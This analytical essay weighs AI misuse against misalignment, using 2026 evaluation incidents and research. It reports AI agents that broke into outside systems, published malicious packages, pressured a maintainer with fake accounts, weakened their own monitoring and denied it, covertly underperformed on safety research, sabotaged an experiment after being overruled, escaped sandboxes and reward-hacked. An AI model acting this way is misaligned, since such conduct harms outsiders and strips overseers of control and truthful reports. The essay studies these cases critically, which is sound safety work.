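Filtering out text about AI cut misaligned choices by about a third on one set of questions and by nearly half on the other. Some of the remaining 31% and 22% may be guesswork rather than the effect of other causes, because a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option of the two half the time. The filter also removed far more than fiction, including news and research about AI, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect comes from films and novels.

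After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which simple imitation doesn't explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later. They tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, which is very different from testing an agent at work.

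Other research points to a second cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts an Anthropic finding that broader misalignment can emerge from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. The broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers used extra documents to break the link the model had learned between reward hacking and being bad. The two causes seem to have worked together, with the rewards teaching the model to cheat and what it had learned from text about cheats leading it to misbehave in other ways.

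### If the imitation explanation is true

The Next Web (2026) takes Anthropic's explanation to mean that the test resembled a familiar plot and the model continued it, and that this isn't mysterious in the way a model with real goals would be. That may be correct about the cause, but it doesn't remove the risk. If an agent sends a blackmail email because it is imitating HAL, and nobody wanted it to, the behaviour is still misalignment.

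The explanation should still change some estimates. It makes the blackmail tests weaker evidence that capable systems work out for themselves that they should avoid being switched off, because a model that has read about this many times doesn't need to work it out. It isn't evidence that they couldn't work it out. It also suggests that tests built like film plots may produce more misbehaviour than ordinary work does. Misbehaviour during routine office tasks that don't resemble a known story would be harder to explain as imitation.

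If imitation is a major cause, misalignment may also be easier to prevent, which is a reason to think it less likely. Developers can add good examples to the training text, and in the small models this worked much better than removing bad ones. So people who study or warn about AI risk needn't stop publishing for fear of teaching models to misbehave. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never blackmailed anyone in its test, but acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out a model that would choose to take catastrophic action.

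The problem could also grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a worry from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that models may behave much worse once they begin to see themselves as superhuman AI, because their training text portrays such systems far more darkly than it portrays ordinary assistants. If he is right, people who dismiss a scenario because it resembles a film should instead treat the resemblance as a reason to expect that behavior from a model.

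## Weigh the case for putting misuse first

People who put misuse first have arguments besides comparing misalignment to a film. They can argue that people with harmful aims certainly exist and have misused earlier technologies, that misuse requires less of an AI system than misalignment does, and that AI is a tool whose use people control. Only the last argument depends on what AI systems are like.

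### Motive, history and the number of conditions

The argument from motive is that some people want to cheat, spy on or kill others, and a capable AI system can help them. We already know such people exist, but researchers still disagree about whether AI systems will have dangerous aims. So harm from misuse is certain, while harm from misalignment is only possible.

The premises are true, but the conclusion compares small-scale misuse with catastrophic misalignment. Small-scale misalignment is certain too, since some chatbots already flatter their users. The existence of criminals is only weak evidence that someone will use AI to cause a catastrophe, because most criminals want money and need a working society to spend it in, and very few people want to kill millions.

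The argument from history is that people have used other powerful technologies to cause harm and will do the same with AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes the wave of terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite and the 15-year-olds who brought down leading shopping sites in the early days of the internet. No earlier technology pursued aims of its own, so misalignment looks unprecedented.

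But dynamite can't pursue goals, so its history would contain no misalignment whether or not AI is prone to it. The likelihood ratio is about 1, which means history is almost no evidence about misalignment, though it is good evidence that people will misuse AI. The evidence about how bad that misuse will be is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders answered early internet attacks with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, but only after a painful period in which attackers had the advantage.

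The argument about conditions is that misuse requires fewer of them. Misuse needs a capable system and a person with bad intentions, while misalignment needs a capable system, an unintended aim and a failure to notice that aim in time. Each added condition lowers the probability, so on this argument misalignment is less likely.

However, having more conditions guarantees a lower probability only if they include all the conditions of the other event, and misalignment doesn't need a malicious user. Both catastrophes need a capable system, so that factor cancels out:

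P(misuse catastrophe) / P(misalignment catastrophe) = P(someone uses a capable system for mass harm and succeeds) / P(a capable system pursues a harmful aim and nobody stops it)

We can't tell from the number of conditions which of the two probabilities on the right is larger. "Succeeds" also includes several unstated conditions. For a biological attack, Kapoor and Narayanan list getting the materials, using specialised equipment and having practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

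Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends dealing with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. This argument may justify starting work on misuse sooner, but it doesn't show that misuse is the larger danger. If preventing misalignment takes many years of research, waiting until the danger is close could be a mistake.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument about human control at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still transform society. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

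Narayanan and Kapoor's case against catastrophic misalignment starts with how organisations adopt technology. A system has to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Adoption in safety-critical fields takes decades, which leaves time to find such faults. Organisations can also monitor their systems, limit each one to the access its task requires, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. A system might deceive its testers, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

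On misuse, they argue that developers can't make a model that refuses every harmful request, because the harm depends on context the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The main defences therefore have to work after the model has answered, such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

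The essay only partly supports ranking misuse first. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends, including terrorism and cyberwarfare, than about misalignment. But if AI is a normal technology, they expect inequality, job losses, surveillance and similar social harms to matter far more than any catastrophe, and much of that harm comes from social structure. They also think secure infrastructure and good cybersecurity protect against both misuse and misalignment. If so, the ranking matters less when deciding which defences to build.

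They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or not, and further observations settled it. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it depends mainly on events that haven't happened yet.

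### A critic's objections

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 post by the blogger oliviahelens, disputes this classification. It argues that the danger from AI is more like that of nuclear war than that of an asteroid, because it depends on billions of choices about how to use AI, on attackers, and on behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

The classification affects the ranking less than this dispute suggests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that misalignment cannot cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance that it carries a 10% risk of one. The overall probability is 2%, and the expected harm is the same as for any other 2% risk of the same catastrophe. The speculative nature of the risk is a reason to do more research, which could move the estimate to 0% or 10%, but it isn't a reason to discount the risk below 2%.

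A stronger objection is that people use AI without waiting for evidence that it is reliable. According to oliviahelens, many already let it answer their messages unsupervised, the American armed forces use it widely, and competing companies have an incentive to accept errors. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their essay explicitly excludes military AI, but that exclusion leaves a large gap in an argument about which decisions people will entrust to machines.

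The critic also thinks two of their predictions are failing. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By the critic's figures, language models had already passed the median member of the public at forecasting but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, so that prediction was in doubt but hadn't failed. On persuasion, the critic cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information, was usually more persuasive than human debaters. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't fairly test whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters because people would find it much harder to control a system that could talk them out of stopping it.

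A person can reject the "normal technology" view without ranking misalignment first. The same critic calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could help someone make them without acting on its own.

### What changed in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe the essay, he accepted their view that AI affects jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary regulation. They replied that their claim about misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They expect many poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and note that models anyone can download are only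 months behind the best ones.

This suggests a better argument for putting misuse first than the original essay offered. A misaligned system can do great damage only once it has access to something important, and organisations usually grant such access slowly, whereas a criminal can act without their permission.

The argument lost some of its force in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had adopted those agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They have also significantly changed their position on controlling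 agents. They used to say that control needs no breakthroughs, but now say that it is not a solved problem and will keep up with capability only if people invest enough in it.

They still regard the incidents as mainly security failures, and known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also think the incidents support their view that AI changes gradually, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is somewhat reassuring, but if an agent had hidden its traces well, nobody could have publicised it.

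In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan defended the framework as correct unless there is a sudden break, for example through AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. People who expect such a break within a few years can accept the whole framework and still fear misalignment.

### Does harm require a will?

The podcast guests who blamed human misuse relied on a simpler version of the tool view and left two steps of their argument unstated. With those filled in, as steps 2 and 4, it runs:

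1. AI systems have no will of their own.
2. A system without a will can't pursue anything that people didn't choose.
3. Any harm therefore comes from a human decision.
4. People can correct that decision before the harm becomes catastrophic.
5. The danger is therefore misuse, not misalignment.

The first step may be true. Archer and Suhendra defend something close to it in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a course of action already under way but can't reassess whether it still makes sense. They therefore deny that Claude's blackmail in tests or the Hugging Face breach is evidence of rogue AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also rejects the word "rogue" as misleadingly human. But a system that can't recognise that its plan has become absurd is likely to carry on with it. That is still a reason for concern,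 and Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks.

The second step is false. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes the worm that the graduate student Robert Morris released in November 1988. It copied itself from computer to computer, worked too well, and within a day had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. The worm had no will, but its only aims were those Morris had written into it, so a defender of the tool view could call the episode human error.

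Trained systems are harder to explain that way. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race, though nobody told it to circle. They expect agents built like this to be more useless than dangerous in the real world. They may be right, but that prediction is about how competent the agents are, not whether they have aims of their own.

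A system needs only goal-directed behaviour to have an unintended aim. It must keep bringing about the same result when circumstances change, for example by finding another route when someone blocks the first. A chess engine wants nothing, but it behaves this way, and its opponent should expect it to answer every threat to its king. Researchers can test for such behaviour by putting obstacles in a system's way, without first settling whether machines can want things.

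The third step is true only in a weak sense. People build and launch every AI system, so some human decision always comes before the harm, but that doesn't make the harm misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan think companies should be liable for what their agents do, but a company can be liable for harm it didn't intend, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite.

The fourth step is the one that matters. If people can reliably stop AI systems in time, misalignment will do limited damage even when the systems are strongly goal-directed. If they can't, people won't be safe just because the systems lack a will. A supporter of the tool view would therefore do better to argue that human control will keep up with AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan cautiously do.

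### What people did with AI in 2025 and 2026

The record of actual misuse supports putting misuse first more strongly than any claim about whether AI has a will. But much of that record consists of attempts, and even where there are victims, it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

Reports of computer intrusions became more serious during the period. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing and malware. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports that attackers were mostly adding AI to tools they already had. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities. Account bans are evidence of attempted misuse, but they don't establish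 that anyone suffered a loss.

A month later, Anthropic reported that it believed a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, though they couldn't yet tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. OpenAI's reassuring finding from October 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the risk in late 2026.

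Fraudsters use AI to reach more people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and staff who typed prompts into ChatGPT. Anvilogic, a security company, summarises OpenAI's earlier findings about scam networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used the model to contact victims, translate messages, invent experts and organise their own work. Fraud hurts people, but measuring AI's effect requires knowing how much the same gangs would have stolen without it. Neither the number of banned accounts nor the total losses to fraud can show that difference.

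More detail is available about the effects of the influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake research organisation whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

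The rating covers the whole campaign, and AI's part in it seems to have been modest. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the fake organisation published seemed to be original research by its employees. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the campaign's claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they were reporting to their bosses and had reason to exaggerate.

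The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. Its AI-written comments on social media appeared to get little attention. The campaign did get articles published, but the number of articles doesn't show whether they changed any reader's mind.

The evidence on biological weapons is about what AI might make possible, not harm it has done. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, though this doesn't show that they would. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens asserts that the best models already give meaningful help, while Kapoor and Narayanan stress the practical steps that remain. Both could be right, because a model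 might teach a novice a great deal without making a finished weapon much more likely. This uncertainty matters more for the ranking than another hundred fraud cases would, because an engineered pandemic is one of the few kinds of misuse that could kill as many people as the worst misalignment scenarios.

### Why incident counts favour misuse

Misuse is easier to count than misalignment. Fraud victims complain, and OpenAI has published reports on malicious users for two and a half years. When an agent pursues the wrong aim, often only its developer can see what happened. Fortune (2026) pointed out in March that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, have no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns of underreporting and gives two examples from May and June 2026 that came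 to light only later. It argues that even the European reporting duty has important limitations.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 cases of misuse and 200 cases of misalignment happen in a year, and that 10% of the misuse cases and 2% of the misalignment cases become public. The public record would contain 100 cases of misuse and four of misalignment, a ratio of 25 to 1, although the true ratio is 5 to 1.

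The counts also miss a lot of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, so one company may see only part of an operation. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no account for a company to ban. Nobody knows whether these gaps are larger than the gaps for misalignment.

The counts also depend on how much opportunity each problem has had to occur. Millions of people have been able to misuse chatbots since late 2022, whereas agents that work alone for many hours are much newer. A fairer comparison would divide cases of misuse by the number of users and cases of misalignment by the hours agents spend working with little supervision. Neither rate is available for the industry as a whole.

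We would learn little about catastrophes even from perfect counts of small incidents. Neither misuse nor misalignment of AI has killed a million people. If the yearly chance of such an event had stayed constant since ChatGPT's release, four years without one would rule out, for either risk, only a chance above about 53% a year (at 95% confidence).

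## Weigh harm that nobody asked for

We can learn more about misalignment from a few well-documented cases than from counts of incidents. In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems unrelated to their tasks. Developers and government testers then published long accounts of what the agents did and wrote while working. How much these cases should change anyone's mind depends on how training could produce such behaviour and on what people had set up beforehand.

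### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever led to high scores. The grader can check only what its designers thought of. If a coding task counts as finished when its tests pass, a program that passes them without working gets the same score as one that works.

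An example with invented numbers shows how fast cheating could spread. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time, cheating always passes, and the model cheats on 1% of attempts at the start. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average score, the odds of cheating grow fivefold per round. After three rounds, the model cheats on 56% of attempts. Real training is messier, and developers fix tasks when they notice models gaming them.

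A model can learn to push past limits in the same way. If giving up never earns a reward, training doesn't teach the model when to stop, and it may come to treat a restriction as one more obstacle. To counter this, Anthropic has designed exercises that make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure.

Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of the training of Claude Mythos 5, partly because staff found the model more usable without them. Anthropic calls this a mistake in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It later trained a version with more of the exercises and scored that version and the released model for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

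Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to game its grading. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. So cheating learned in training can lead to much more serious behaviour.

But that doesn't establish what caused any particular incident. In its training records, Anthropic found that models argued their way past a constraint in roughly 2 to 4% of attempts, most often by reasoning that the tests wouldn't check whether they had followed it. The rate didn't rise during training, though it should have if training were steadily rewarding this behavior, and the company found no single root cause.

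### Four questions to ask about a case

- Did it happen on a real system or in a simulation? A real break-in proves that the behaviour can reach outsiders, but nobody can run it again under the same conditions. Researchers can repeat a simulation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, but the model may notice that it is in one and behave differently.
- Did anyone prompt it? There are degrees here. People may have asked for the harm itself (which is misuse), asked for something close to it, made the honest route impossible, or asked only for routine work.
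- Is it a single case or a measured rate? A rate applies only to situations like those tested, and researchers who go looking for failures will tend to find situations with high rates.
- Did the developer report it, or did somebody else? Developers have the fullest records and a reason to play faults down. They might also want to advertise how capable their models are. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst mocks Anthropic's first disclosure as a boast that it had more break-ins than OpenAI.

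No study does well on all four. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that testing for misalignment is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing for capability, because it has to show whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the chance, not just what it can do.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

All four of Anthropic's cases happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. An outside partner had built the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's public products, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits.

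| Model | What it did | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outside organisation's machine | Changed settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional one with nearly the same name | Downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
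| Internal research model | Took the internet for a replica and broke into an outside system | Unauthorised access | It stopped after recognising that the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs | 15 outside machines installed it, and the model entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

The harm from the Mythos 5 run was limited. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, and PyPI removed the software within an hour.

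Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed the real targets they attacked were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the cases to two forms of misalignment, namely biased reading of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

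The evidence of biased reading is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output it had received during the incident, on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

The researchers then restarted the run from earlier points and changed what the model saw. At one point, when they gave it stronger signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted as before. It abandoned its route to PyPI only when the researchers told it outright, in a line of output, that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

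A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The model's recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the reminder did.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. In reruns, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. The rate fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. A model like this might be fairly easy to correct if somebody thinks of the instruction in advance.

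The other two cases are mixed. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times. The research model decided to stop, which looks exemplary, but it backed away in less than 6% of reruns from the same point.

We can't get a useful rate from the incidents. The first three involved six runs out of about 141,000 searched, but nobody knows how many of the other runs put a model in a comparable position. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The research organisation METR is investigating independently with wide access to the records, so the evidence may soon no longer depend on Anthropic's account.

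### The UK AI Security Institute's case

UK AISI's case also began with hacking exercises, but here the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises from 25 to 28 July 2026, according to the report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

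In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and it tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the change. UK AISI knows of no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

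At first, UK AISI didn't know whether the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, agents periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.

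With about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

A prohibition worked better than facts about the victim. When the team also added a section telling the model not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 replays, or 12%. That is a large drop, but the remaining attacks are worrying because the instruction was so plain.

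The model also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They think this was a form of motivated reasoning by Mythos 5, probably driven by the goal of completing the task. They warn that their evidence about training is indirect.

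This mismatch between answers and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also seemed more aware that researchers might be testing it.

### What newer models did

Both organisations then built wider simulations. UK AISI placed eight models in 100 hacking exercises and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic measured how often models took any severely harmful action in an exercise with no permitted solution. It also measured how often they tried to escape a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, in a separate set of ordinary programming tasks.

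| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action | Anthropic: tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is the worst of these four on every test, and its successors do much better. But the rate for Opus 5 depends heavily on the test. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to bring out bad behaviour. The 31% and the 1% therefore don't contradict each other, and neither is an estimate of how often Opus 5 misbehaves at work.

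The improvement is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of UK AISI's runs, while its successors did much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer Claude models are better aligned or just better at noticing such tests.

The rate for OpenAI's models rose instead, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was given were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

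### OpenAI's published cases

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The best known is the Hugging Face break-in described earlier.

Another agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". In a case like this, the breached organisation may not know there is anything to report.

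ABC News (2026) reports two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a different kind of failure. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and it didn't disclose that it was doing less on the safety work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

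The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. For many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. That makes the motive look better, but the behavior is still misalignment, because the developers wanted either full effort or an honest refusal and got neither. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

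### Laboratory scenarios, 2025 and 2026

Before these incidents, the best-known evidence came from fictional scenarios such as the blackmail test, which newer Claude models pass. In the same 2025 research, Aengus Lynch and others reported that models from several companies would also leak company secrets or take actions that could lead to a death in scenarios where their goals conflicted with those of their employers.

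*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) looks for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and the project's leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it made the run look successful and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions. In eight other runs, it intervened without permission but told the team. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, intervened secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs, though most of them sometimes intervened openly.

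The team searched for a scenario that would produce failures and refined this one partly by testing it on Gemini, so the figures don't rank the models fairly. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Suspicion of a test therefore doesn't obviously explain the sabotage, but 20 runs are too few to rule it out. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Google, but the team published its transcripts for others to check.

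In a second scenario, the founder of a failing company asks GPT-5.5 to help hide a payment to himself from investors. In one run, the model removed the payment from a company file at his request, which is misuse because he intended the deception. In another run, it warned the investors after he told it to stop taking actions. This is misalignment by the definition used here because the model secretly overruled its user, even though many people would approve of the warning. The same model in the same scenario can therefore provide evidence for either side of the ranking.

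Lynch and colleagues also mention a case that happened outside any test. After the maintainer of a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Grade the evidence

| Evidence | Setting | What people had asked for | Case or rate | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins | Real systems | Hacking a practice target | Four cases, seven runs | Developer |
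| UK AISI's incident | Real people and services | Hacking a practice target | Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs | Government tester |
| UK AISI's replay and exercises | Simulation | Hacking a practice target | Rates for up to eight models | Government tester |
| Hugging Face and Medicare breaches | Real systems | An evaluation task, in the Hugging Face case | Separate cases | Developer |
| Weaker work on safety research | Matched coding tasks | Ordinary research help | 10% against 16% | Developer |
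| Gemini's sabotage | Simulation | An experiment the model had objected to | 11 of 20 runs | Researchers, some at a competitor |

UK AISI's work deserves the most weight because it combines a real incident with a controlled replay, and UK AISI didn't build the model. But it ran the faulty exercise, so it also had its own part in the incident to explain. The safety research result is less dramatic, and only OpenAI has reported it, but it is the best evidence of misaligned behaviour when nobody had asked for anything resembling an attack.

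### Three ways to play the cases down

One less alarming explanation is that the models were just too persistent. This fits UK AISI's incident and the break-ins by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 well. Both models kept attacking outsiders to finish their exercise, and the effect of a reminder faded within three turns, which also looks like persistence. The explanation fits the other two break-ins less well, because the research model stopped its attack and the early Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up. OpenAI tentatively offers the same explanation for the cases involving monitoring. Over-persistence can't explain the safety research result, where the model did too little, or Gemini's sabotage of its own assignment.

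Over-persistence is also a form of misalignment, because a system that pursues a task past limits its developers meant to keep is pursuing something they didn't intend. It is a less worrying form, though, since an agent that overdoes an assigned task is easier to anticipate than one with a lasting aim of its own.

Another reading is based on the artificial settings, in which the models had instructions to hack something, lacked their usual safeguards, and faced tasks they often couldn't solve honestly. Constellation Research reports the objection that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents.

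This is a good reason not to apply the measured rates to everyday work. It explains less of the sandbox result, where Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs while doing ordinary software tasks, although those tasks too were impossible within the rules. It doesn't explain the personal attack on the library's maintainer, because that happened outside a test.

In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every model that did severe harm had described the situation as fake in some way, which it was. Mythos 5 and the research model drew the same conclusion in the real incidents, but they were wrong. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its actions are real isn't safe if it can't tell real situations from simulated ones.

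The third explanation is bad configuration. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the Hugging Face incident more as a failure of containment than as a story about an attacker, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's cases in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. Anthropic agrees that its incidents wouldn't have occurred if the partner had isolated the exercises properly. In UK AISI's case the open connection was deliberate, but Cyber Daily reports that the testers had misconfigured the tasks, leaving no apparent solution and pushing the models towards more transgressive approaches.

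Bad configuration let the agents reach outsiders, so human error contributed to most of these cases. But it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs of Anthropic's simulated exercise, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. Both models faced the same exercise, so most of that gap must come from the models.

Together, the three readings remove much of the drama from the break-ins. None of them accounts for the covertly weaker safety research.

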